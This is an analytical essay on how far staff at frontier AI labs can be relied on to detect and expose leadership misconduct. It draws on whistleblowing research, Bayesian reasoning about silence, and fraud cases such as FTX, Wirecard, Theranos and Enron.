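# How far AI lab employees can be trusted as a check on leadership misconduct

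## The argument that staff would notice and speak up

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models. Their leaders make many of the labs' most important decisions in private, so outsiders often look to the staff when judging whether to trust those leaders. Lab employees work close to the decisions, and many of them worry openly about what AI could do. According to this argument, employees would know if the leaders were deceiving anyone, and they would object or leave.

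Drake Thomas made this argument briefly in late 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers and lab employees argue. He was commenting on a post that accused Anthropic's leaders of misleading people and backing away from promises. Thomas found it "extremely implausible" that the leaders were working together to deceive employees about the company's mission while really chasing profit. One of his reasons, given in a footnote, was that Anthropic is full of the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest over such things, which makes it "such a rough environment to maintain this conspiracy in".

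Thomas works for Anthropic on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. He knows things about the company that his readers do not, but he is also one of the employees whose judgement they must trust to accept the argument. In a separate discussion of whether owning shares biases Anthropic's staff, he acknowledged other pressures on his thinking, including his social circle, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. He thought the value of his shares mattered very little by comparison, and added that readers were entitled not to believe him.

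Thomas was replying to a commenter who had described two possible worlds. In both, Anthropic's employees hear an internal explanation for each awkward episode, find it convincing and stay. The explanations are true in the first world, but in the second the leaders no longer reliably pursue the mission, and they hide this using persuasion and information that the staff lack. Thomas and the original poster both thought this was the wrong pair of worlds to worry about. But the second world shows a gap in the footnote. Employees who would quit over being deceived have to discover the deception first, and until they do, their willingness to quit protects nobody.

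### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If there were serious misconduct, some employees would have access: they would be in a position to see the facts that make it up.
2. Some of those employees would show recognition: they would understand that what they saw was misconduct.
3. Some of those who understood would use voice, which means objecting inside the company or outside it, or exit, which means leaving because of the objection. Outsiders would be able to tell.
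4. Outsiders have seen no such signal.
5. So there is probably no serious misconduct.

The first three premises must all hold, which can be much less likely than any one of them holding. Someone who is 80% sure that staff would have access, 80% sure that staff with access would recognize misconduct, and 80% sure that staff who recognized it would visibly protest should expect a visible protest only about 51% of the time.

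Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only what outsiders should believe about the leaders. People often also want the staff to provide protection, which requires the further premise that an objection would have an effect. A check is a person or body able to detect misconduct, make it known and help to stop it. An employee who sees everything and tells everyone is a good source of evidence, but still a poor check if the leaders can safely ignore them.

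The FBI's forensic laboratory shows that staff can notice misconduct and speak up without stopping it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes how Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997 about serious faults in the laboratory's methods, and they ignored him. The scandal broke in 1998, and a later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. Whitehurst had access to the evidence, recognised the faults and spoke up for about six years, but the misconduct continued. The case also weakens the fourth premise. Whitehurst was protesting to his superiors, so an outsider who took the lack of a public scandal as a good sign would have been wrong.

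### What counts as misconduct

Leadership misconduct means serious wrongdoing by those who run a company: fraud; deceiving the board, staff, public or regulators; hiding known dangers; or secretly breaking commitments. It does not include honest errors, such as when a chief executive says a model is safe, believes it, and turns out to be mistaken. It also excludes dropping a safety policy and announcing the change, because the announcement deceives nobody, though people who relied on the old policy may be justifiably furious.

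Self-serving bias is harder to classify. Thomas thought the more likely danger at Anthropic was that well-intentioned leaders would damage their own mission, and listed ways this could happen. Leaders might hold mistaken or biased beliefs about what serves the mission, report events selectively under social pressure without any sense that they were deceiving anyone, fail to think through a decision's consequences, or simply neglect something they should have done. They could do all of this without conspiring, and most of it falls short of misconduct.

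Other cases are borderline. Suppose most readers take a company's published safety policy for a binding promise, while its leaders consider it open to revision. If the leaders know about the misunderstanding, find it useful and don't correct it, they have gone well beyond honest error and towards deceit.

An employee who would resign over a lie may well share her employer's biases, because she has heard the same explanations from the same colleagues, and so see no reason to resign. Contented staff are therefore some evidence against fraud but much weaker evidence against bad judgement. If AI is as dangerous as many lab employees believe, bad judgement might do just as much harm as fraud.

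### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to improve it (voice). Loyalty helps to explain which they choose because, in Hirschman's words, it "holds exit at bay".

Voice conveys more information than exit. Lowenstein (2025), in an essay on the book, gives the example of a restaurant customer. Telling the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked sends a clear message, even if she ignores it, while not coming back sends a vague one, because the hamburger may have had nothing to do with it. Someone who complains can also complain again or leave later, whereas someone who leaves gives up the chance to complain. In a company, this applies mainly to complaining internally.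 A former employee can still talk to journalists or regulators, but has lost access to meetings and documents, and the standing to raise a concern with colleagues.

Loyalty makes it hard for outsiders to interpret an employee's decision to stay. A loyal employee who discovers something wrong may stay to fix it, and from outside the company she looks the same as a colleague who has discovered nothing. Some loyal employees will complain vigorously in private and others will give their leaders the benefit of the doubt, but outsiders will see neither.

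A resignation in September 2026 shows how much depends on what a departing employee alleges. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, both quit Anthropic and spoke out publicly, announcing his departure on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had drawn more than 115 million views and that Coxon had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

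This shows that at least some Anthropic staff do raise alarms, but Coxon did not accuse the company's leaders of misconduct in the sense defined above. As The Next Web pointed out, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what racing would lead it to do later. He accused the companies of following a reckless course, and they are following it fairly openly.

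On the narrower question of hidden wrongdoing, Coxon's testimony slightly favours Anthropic's leaders. It is stronger evidence than ordinary silence from staff, because he had just shown that he would speak up and he had no Anthropic shares to protect. It is still not strong evidence, because he had been there for only four months.

The fourth premise therefore needs careful wording. "No employee has protested" is false of Anthropic. It is also false of OpenAI, since Thomas mentions in a footnote that people have quit the company in protest. "No employee has alleged serious misconduct by the leaders" needs to be tested for each company and each year. The protests also support the argument in one respect, because they show that some lab employees will leave on principle.

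### How much silence proves

If the fourth premise does hold for a company, and nobody has alleged misconduct, the likelihood ratio measures how far that should lower a suspicion. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by the ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the evidence counts against the claim.

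The numbers that follow are illustrative. Let *n* be the number of people who know about the misconduct, meaning that they have both access and recognition, and let *p* be the probability that any one of them speaks publicly. One person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If each decides independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one speaks with probability

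1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each person who knows about misconduct has an independent 10% chance of speaking up (*p* = 0.1), the chance that at least one of five people speaks is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With fifty people, it is over 99%. Now suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion of misconduct, or odds of 1 to 9, and nobody makes false allegations. If five people would know, silence has a probability of 0.59 if there is misconduct and 1 if there is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.59. Silence then lowers the odds to 0.59 to 9, a probability of about 6%. If fifty people would know, the ratio is about 0.005, and the probability falls to about 0.06%.

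| People who know (*n*) | Chance that someone speaks | Likelihood ratio of silence | A 10% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.59 | 6.2% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.06% |

The argument depends on how many people must take part in the misconduct or would inevitably learn of it, so the table leaves out company size. A lab with 5,000 employees and a start-up with twenty both belong in the second row if five people know. Two or three executives might be enough to give the board a false account of a safety review, whereas secretly training a large model in breach of a public commitment would probably involve dozens of engineers. Silence from the same workforce can therefore be strong evidence against secret training but weak evidence that the board hasn't been misled.

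The number of people who know a secret is easily confused with the number on the payroll, even in published estimates. Grimes used the expression above as a yearly rate of exposure, φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of conspirators and *p* is each one's chance of leaking in a year. The probability of exposure over *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*φ). He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it broke. For the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which lasted about six years, the estimate was roughly 4 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis for 25 years, gave almost the same figure. The FBI laboratory gave about 2.5 in 10,000.

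For PRISM, Grimes set *N* at 30,000, the NSA's entire staff, while noting that far fewer people would have known. He chose the high figure to give supposed conspirators every advantage, because he was arguing against the belief that scientists had faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. Such plots would involve huge numbers of people, and he concluded that any conspiracy of a thousand or more soon becomes untenable.

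The same figures mislead when applied to a small circle of executives and engineers. If fifty people at a lab know of some misconduct and leak at the rate Grimes derived from the FBI case, the chance of exposure within five years is about 6%, and five years without a leak would lower a 10% suspicion only to 9.5%. But that rate assumes 500 people knew the FBI secret. If only the 28 hair analysts knew, the rate per person is about eighteen times higher. The chance of exposure at the lab then rises to 63%, and five years of silence lowers the suspicion to 4%. Both calculations use the same historical facts and differ only in the guess about who knew.

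*p* is also not a fixed trait of a workforce. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy defectible if defectors lose little and gain a lot. When a supposed conspiracy is defectible and nobody defects, we have reason to doubt it exists. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, accepts this but argues that it justifies only a weak suspicion of the theory, which someone still has to investigate, because what defectors stand to lose and gain can change. A member of a White House plot to play down COVID-19 could have expected a reward for confessing to the incoming Biden administration in early 2021, but trouble for confessing to a second Trump administration. Conspirators can also anticipate defection and increase the penalties for it. A lab's employees may be as principled this year as last but less likely to speak up, because a new contract penalizes it more heavily.

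The formula's weakest point is the assumption that people decide independently. Multiplying 1 − *p* by itself fifty times is valid only if one person's silence has no bearing on the next person's. Grimes acknowledges this assumption and makes it again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Colleagues at a lab don't decide independently. They hear the same explanation at the same meeting, work under similar contracts, and may each reason that if something were wrong, somebody better placed would have said so. Decisions to speak up can cluster too. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees responded to Coxon's post by publicly agreeing with it. Their support is some evidence, but weaker than if all three had reached the same view separately and spoken unprompted.

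A small change to the example makes silence much weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose there is misconduct, fifty people have seen the facts, and the leaders give them all the same innocent explanation. Half the time it convinces everyone, and nobody speaks. The other half of the time it convinces no one, and each person speaks with probability 0.2. The average employee still speaks with probability 0.1, as before, but the chance that anyone speaks falls from over 99% to about 50%. Silence now lowers the 10% suspicion only to about 5%, rather than to almost nothing. Even with five thousand witnesses the figure would still be about 5%, because the same explanation would still convince all of them half the time.

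## Who uncovers corporate fraud, and how much stays hidden

The 10% chance of speaking up in the examples so far was invented. Real corporate frauds offer better figures, because researchers can trace who exposed each known case. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) did this for 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding the cases that a company's own management or board revealed, employees exposed only 17% of the frauds, though this was more than any other group.

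### Tracing a fraud to whoever exposed it

The three economists started from shareholder lawsuits. When bad news sends a US company's share price down sharply, law firms file a class action for the shareholders almost automatically, so a fraud big enough to hurt shareholders was unlikely to surface without one. Of 2,171 suits filed between 1996 and 2004, 501 were against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. Many such suits are frivolous, so the economists removed those that judges had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They also removed some special types in which the company's managers weren't the wrongdoers, which left 230. They then dropped 14 suits over optimistic forecasts because the company couldn't have foreseen the bad news when it made them, leaving 216.

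The remaining 216 cases are still only allegations. Companies almost always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing, so the economists couldn't separate deliberate deceit from gross negligence or error. They call all the cases frauds for convenience, but some would not count as leadership misconduct as defined earlier.

The economists read about 800 news articles per case. A law student and at least one of the economists coded each case independently. A year later, the economists divided up the cases and coded them all again without looking at the earlier answers. They were looking for "the initial force that starts the landslide of a scandal", which is often not the person the press later celebrated. For Enron, they credit a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the media called the Enron whistleblower. Share prices fell by about 20% on average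 in the two days around the dates they picked, which suggests they had found when the real news came out.

Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later, making a profit if the price has fallen. They have good reason to spread news of a fraud but little reason to put their names to it, since the company might sue them or cut them off from information. Because short sellers hide their role, Dyck and colleagues credited them with exposing a fraud if short selling in the three months before the news broke was more than three standard deviations above its level a year earlier. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22, and ten of the extra cases had previously counted as the company's own disclosures. The rule is generous, because heavy short selling shows that traders expected bad news but not that they broke it.

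### Who came first

Management or the board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, usually after new managers had taken over or a financial crisis had forced a restructuring. The table shows who revealed the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
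| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 14% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, was surprisingly bad at uncovering fraud, given that its job includes protecting investors from it. So were auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's financial statements. Auditors see internal records that journalists and short sellers don't, so lack of access can't explain their poor results.

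Incentives also help explain why auditors don't expose more fraud. The company pays its auditor and can replace it. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by another outsider and 5% of auditors at large companies generally. Exposing a fraud didn't noticeably help them win new clients either. Auditors also tend to see their job as checking the figures the company supplies, which is narrower than looking for fraud.

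After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which moved the hiring of auditors from management to independent directors. Auditors' share of the cases rose afterward from 6% to 24%. The later figure rests on only nine cases, and so much else changed at the same time that Dyck and colleagues couldn't say which reform was responsible. Still, the rise suggests that auditors with much the same access can become far better at detecting fraud when their incentives change. Employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, even though the act also gave whistleblowers new protection.

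The economists argue that employees came top because they learn about fraud in the course of their ordinary work. A short seller has to search through financial reports for problems that usually aren't there. At the power company Northeast Utilities, an engineer came across management's misbehaviour while trying to maintain safety standards. He had little to gain from exposing it, but finding it had taken him almost no extra effort.

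This advantage seems to matter less for the biggest frauds. Groups with inside information were about 15 percentage points more likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud, but the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once the economists weighted the cases by size. Large scandals attract people, especially journalists, who are willing to spend months gathering information.

"Employee" is also a broad category here, so the 17% overstates how often rank-and-file staff exposed their leaders. The category includes a chief executive who resigned soon after taking the job and forced his company to admit the fraud, a chief financial officer, a corporate controller and an assistant treasurer. It also includes engineers and a management trainee, but many of the named whistleblowers held senior jobs or worked close to the accounts.

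Dyck and colleagues believe that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If they are right, the first premise of the argument about lab staff held in nearly all 216 cases, but an employee was the first to go public in only 26. The study can't show how often employees in the other cases failed to recognise the fraud and how often they recognised it and kept quiet. Retaliation against whistleblowers gives employees a good reason to keep quiet, and employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where informants can often claim a large reward.

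### The frauds that nobody exposed

All these cases eventually came to light. To judge how much we can infer when nobody reports fraud, we also need to know how many frauds are never discovered. Nobody can count hidden frauds directly, but we can see what turns up when people suddenly search one group of companies much harder than the rest.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. It collapsed after the fraud at Enron, one of its clients, came out in late 2001. Its remaining clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books carefully. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*

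Suppose that a fraction *f* of companies were committing fraud before the collapse, and that a fraud normally has a probability *d* of coming to light. Two assumptions make it possible to calculate *d*:

1. Fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, so *f* is the same for both.
2. The extra scrutiny exposed every existing fraud at Andersen's former clients.

The share of companies exposed is then *f* among the former Andersen clients and *f* × *d* among the others. Dividing the second share by the first gives *d*, the normal chance of detection. For instance, if frauds came to light at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies, *d* would be a third.

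The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Since nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, companies couldn't have behaved better in anticipation of it. The answer depended on the type of fraud:

| Type of misconduct | Cases exposed | Estimated chance of detection |
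|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts that a company had to correct, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud in general | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct that led to SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most, because new auditors are well placed to find false accounts but would struggle to find, say, a secret price-fixing deal. Their best estimate, from pooling those rows, is that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

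Two tests support the first assumption, despite what happened to Andersen. The economists compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud or likely fraud for 1998 to 2000, and the clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They also compared frauds exposed between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and again found no significant difference. If Andersen's clients had simply been more prone to fraud, the gap in exposed frauds should have persisted.

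The second assumption is almost certainly false. If some frauds at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden even then, the true total was higher than the economists assumed, and the normal chance of detection is below a third.

They then estimated how common fraud is. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. If only a third of frauds come out, the true figure is about three times as high, or 10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. The weakness of this estimate is that it applies the one-third rate, which comes mainly from false accounts, to securities fraud of all kinds. Using the 47% detection rate for securities fraud in general lowers the result to 7%. But most estimates by other methods are higher. For example, chief financial officers in one survey thought that about 18% of companies manage their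 earnings to misrepresent performance.

So the 10% suspicion in the earlier examples is a reasonable base rate for a large listed US company in those years. It may not suit an AI lab in 2026, because the law has changed since then and leadership misconduct at a lab includes deceptions about safety that would never appear in these data.

### About 4% of all frauds

Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how often employees expose fraud. Employees were the first to expose 26 of the 216 known cases, or 12%. If only a third of frauds ever become known, employees expose about 4% of all frauds. The confidence interval for the detection rate alone would give a range of 3% to 5%.

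If ten employees knew about a typical fraud and made independent decisions, a 4% chance that any of them would expose it implies a chance of only about 0.4% for each, much lower than the 10% used in the earlier examples. On these figures, if no employee has exposed a fraud, the likelihood ratio is 0.96 and a 10% suspicion falls only to 9.6%. If nobody else has exposed one either, the ratio is 0.67 and the suspicion falls to about 7%.

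These numbers are rough, partly because the studies define fraud differently. The 12% comes from settled shareholder lawsuits and the one-third mainly from false accounts. If the detection rate were 47% rather than one-third, employees would expose nearly 6% of frauds.

Secret tips are a bigger problem, because the study credits the media when an employee briefs a reporter and the article mentions no source. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that this understates employees' role. If half the cases credited to journalists and short sellers really began with an employee's tip, employees would have exposed 47 of the 216 cases, which is about 7% of all frauds, detected and undetected.

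The 4% also leaves out frauds that insiders stopped before the public heard of them. If an accountant refuses to book a false sale and persuades her boss to drop the idea, she has acted as a check on misconduct, but no lawsuit will record it. Outsiders who judge a company by what its staff say in public would not learn of it either.

Finally, the estimate counts only employees who were the first to reveal a fraud. Others speak up once a scandal has begun, and may supply the evidence that proves it. The 4% estimate therefore understates how useful employees are to investigators, but these later reports don't help anyone relying on employees for the first warning.

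### Why fraud examiners give staff more credit

Figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, are more encouraging. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they uncovered roughly 24% of the cases, compared with 12% of the 216 alleged frauds at large US companies.

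Most of the gap comes from the kind of fraud ACFE studies. Its cases involve people who enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources, so the employer is usually the victim. About 90% of the cases involved the theft or misuse of assets, such as through fake invoices and padded expenses, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds, and ordinary employees and managers committed most of the rest.

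An employee who notices a colleague's fake invoices can tell her manager, who will normally be glad to know. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went first to their direct supervisor. But if the company's leaders are deceiving investors or the public, an employee who tells her supervisor is reporting the fraud up a chain that ends with the people responsible. The examiners' figures suggest that seniority helps fraudsters avoid detection for longer. The median fraud by an owner or executive ran for 23 months before anyone detected it, compared with 8 months for one by an ordinary employee.

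Very little of this reaches outsiders. Somebody alerted the media in only 1% of cases after a fraud was discovered. A lab's staff could reliably report theft to their managers without the public hearing about any of it, so the examiners' figures support trusting staff as an internal control much more than they support inferring from public silence that there is no misconduct.

### What a private lab lacks

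Both studies of large US frauds drew on companies with publicly traded shares. Short sellers and analysts were the first to uncover the fraud in 43 of the 152 cases (28%). A private lab has no publicly traded shares for short sellers to bet against, and no crowd of stock analysts rating them. The shareholder lawsuits that supplied the cases also depend on a visible fall in a share price.

Other detectors still operate at private companies but have less information to work with. The SEC can pursue a private company for defrauding its investors, but the company doesn't have to publish regular financial reports that might arouse suspicion. It may well have an auditor, but the public won't normally see the auditor's findings. Journalists and employees can expose a private company as they can a listed one. Employees therefore make up a larger part of the remaining protection at a private lab,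 though this doesn't make any of them more likely to speak up.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to listed companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. OpenAI is still private and doesn't plan to list until 2027.

First, a stock market listing makes disclosure compulsory. Anthropic's filings describe its $6.2 billion of debt as substantial, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. The company also disclosed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years. Outsiders can now compare such statements with later ones, and a false statement can bring a lawsuit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires a listed company's audit committee to set up a confidential, anonymous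 channel for employees to raise concerns about accounting.

A public listing also attracts analysts and short sellers. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported that three Wall Street firms had published optimistic price targets for Anthropic within days. Short sellers soon followed, according to the Investing.com report *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. Neither is much evidence about the honesty of Anthropic's leaders. Analysts may rate a company too favourably because their employers want its banking business, and a short seller may only expect the price to drop when the lockup ends and insiders can sell.

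The protection also covers more than false accounts. When the US government charged the auction house Sotheby's with price fixing, shareholders sued the company for concealing that its revenue depended on the scheme. In about 35% of the securities frauds in the economists' original sample, the company had likewise concealed some other breach of the law. A listed lab that hid a serious legal violation could face the same kind of suit, even if its accounts were accurate.

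But short sellers and other market detectors look for secrets that would lower the share price. Suppose a lab's leaders secretly skipped an expensive safety test they had promised to run, and so released a model sooner. The lab's sales might rise, and a short seller who found out would profit only if customers, regulators or other investors cared enough about the broken promise to push the share price down.

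## Who inside the company knew: six fraud cases

Dyck and colleagues believed that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, but their figures show only who exposed each fraud. Trials and official inquiries reveal more about who knew and what everyone else saw. In the six cases below, the number of people who could have exposed the fraud depended little on the size of the workforce. Some frauds needed only a few people. At one company, leaders kept teams apart, so most people's work looked innocent. Other practices were visible to many employees, most of whom thought they were normal.

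### Frauds that a handful of people can run

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm called Alameda Research. *Enron, Blue Bell & FTX* (DeLoach, 2026) describes how customers' deposits went into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and how Alameda used the money for its own bets. Some of it paid for advertising, political donations and luxuries. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them, and more than $8 billion was missing.

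Trial testimony put Bankman-Fried at the centre of the fraud with three colleagues, who pleaded guilty and testified against him. Gary Wang and Nishad Singh ran the software, which let Alameda run up a practically unlimited debt to the exchange. Caroline Ellison ran Alameda. Even among these four, some knew more than others, since Singh said he learned how much money was missing only about two months before the collapse.

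A more conventional company would have had more witnesses to the fraud. FTX had no chief financial officer or chief risk officer, jobs that would normally have put someone in a position to see it, and DeLoach notes that its three-person board held no meetings.

Most other employees at FTX saw an exchange that worked. Many trusted it enough to keep their own savings there, and they lost money. An outsider who knew about those savings might have been reassured, but they were evidence only that the staff didn't know about the fraud.

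One developer, Adam Yedidia, knew more than most. He was a college friend of Bankman-Fried and shared his home in the Bahamas. Yedidia testified that in mid-2022 he learned that Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion. When he asked about the debt, Bankman-Fried told him it might take years to repay, and Yedidia kept working. He didn't understand what the debt meant until that November, when he learned that Alameda had used customers' deposits to repay its lenders, and he resigned.

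The fraud at FTX began when the exchange launched in 2019 and lasted about three and a half years. The news site CoinDesk set off the collapse by publishing details of Alameda's balance sheet. An insider may have leaked the document, but no employee had openly accused the company beforehand.

In early 2018, about a year before FTX opened, roughly half of Alameda's staff quit. Some distrusted Bankman-Fried and complained that the firm's records were so poor that it didn't know how much money it had. *TIME* magazine reported in 2023 that some had taken their concerns to leaders of effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried publicly supported that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

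Most of the people who later trusted FTX with their money never heard the warning. It was also ambiguous, because people often leave failing start-ups, and even those who left disagreed about whether Bankman-Fried was dishonest or just a bad manager. None of them could have reported the later fraud, because they left before FTX existed. Their departure also meant that many of the people most inclined to object to how Bankman-Fried ran a company were gone when FTX began.

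Wirecard, a German payments company, also hid its fraud from all but a few people. It claimed to earn much of its profit through partner firms in Asia and the Middle East. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in trust accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency days later. German prosecutors trace the false accounts back to 2015. To invent the profits, Wirecard needed some executives who controlled dealings with the partners and finance staff who produced the paperwork. Thousands of other employees handled real customer payments and had no reason to see the partners' bank statements.

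Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer for the Asia-Pacific region, learned in early 2018 that finance staff in Singapore seemed to be faking contracts and invoices. He brought in an outside law firm to investigate. Head office then put Jan Marsalek, an executive, in charge of the matter. Prosecutors accuse Marsalek of helping to run the fraud, and he fled when the company collapsed. Gill left under pressure that autumn, taking documents with him, and he and his mother got the story to journalists. The *Financial Times*, which had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015, published its first reports on the Singapore allegations in January 2019.

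Short sellers had made their own allegations in 2016. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, suspected the critics of trying to manipulate the share price. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers. Wirecard survived for almost a year and a half after Gill's evidence became public. His documents helped to raise the alarm, but they concerned suspicious deals in Asia rather than the missing €1.9 billion. That gap was discovered only when auditors tried to confirm the bank balances.

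### A fraud divided into innocent-looking parts

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, claimed that its own technology could accurately run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. In fact its machine, the Edison, handled only about a dozen kinds of test, often unreliably, and the company ran the rest on other manufacturers' equipment. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

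Laboratory staff had to run the tests, so Holmes could not have kept this secret among four people, but she could limit what each team knew. Daniel Edlin, who reported to Holmes for a time, testified that Holmes, her brother, and Sunny Balwani, the chief operating officer, had told him not to discuss work with anyone outside the team directly involved, according to ABC 17 News' *He took a job with his college buddy's sister, Elizabeth Holmes*. Edlin left in December 2016, partly because he no longer believed Theranos could support its claims. By then, more than a year had passed since the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing doubts about the technology.

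Confidentiality of this kind is common in companies with trade secrets, so the rule alone would not have alerted many people. An employee who arranged a demonstration for investors could do honest work without knowing how the company tested the sample. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, said the demonstrations were a facade, according to KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. A visitor saw a finger-prick sample go into an Edison, but three or four employees were waiting to take the cartridge to the laboratory downstairs.

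The laboratory staff had much better access. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reported Cheung's testimony that they often deleted awkward results as "outliers" when a machine failed its quality checks. Discarding an outlier can be legitimate, but Theranos had not defined the term, and nobody was clearly responsible for deciding what counted. The checks used samples with known values, so if the Edison got those wrong, Cheung had little reason to trust its patient results.

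Cheung took her concerns to Balwani, who asked what made her think she was qualified to judge, according to MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*. Her colleague Tyler Shultz raised similar concerns with Holmes by email. His grandfather, the former US secretary of state George Shultz, was on the board, so Cheung was able to explain the problems to him over dinner. Few junior laboratory workers have that kind of access to a director, but he continued to support Holmes.

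Outside inspectors, who might have pieced together the fraud, also saw less than they should have. MassDevice's *Celgene scientist testifies to failed partnerships with Theranos* reported that Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, testified about a state inspection during which Theranos allegedly told employees not to enter the room where it kept the Edisons.

The first critical *Journal* article appeared in October 2015, about two years after Theranos began selling tests to the public in pharmacies. John Carreyrou, who reported the story, said he could not have broken it without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, according to Dark Daily. Employees therefore deserve much of the credit, but all three had worked in or close to the laboratory. Many more staff in sales, software or design would have added almost no one who could have told Carreyrou what he needed to know.

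### Practices that many people saw and treated as normal

The energy company Enron hid some of its misconduct and did some of it almost openly. Its best-known device involved entities called the Raptors. Enron had invested in other companies and had already counted the rise in their shares as profit. To avoid reporting losses if the shares fell, it made deals under which the Raptors would cover the losses. A genuine hedge passes the risk to an outsider, but the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect covering its own losses.

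In 2000 the Raptors let Enron offset about $500 million of investment losses with supposed gains of the same size. Enron's share price and the value of its investments then both fell, and the Raptors could not pay. William Powers, who led the board's inquiry, told the U.S. Senate that these deals had inflated Enron's profits by more than $1 billion over 15 months. That was over 70% of the profits Enron reported for the period.

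Powers also testified that "virtually everyone" from the board down understood that Enron was using its own stock to offset investment losses. Notes from a board finance committee meeting described the scheme as one that "does not transfer economic risk". But the board did not know how much Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, was making from partnerships that did business with Enron, and few other people did. He made at least $30 million, which did not fit what he had told the directors.

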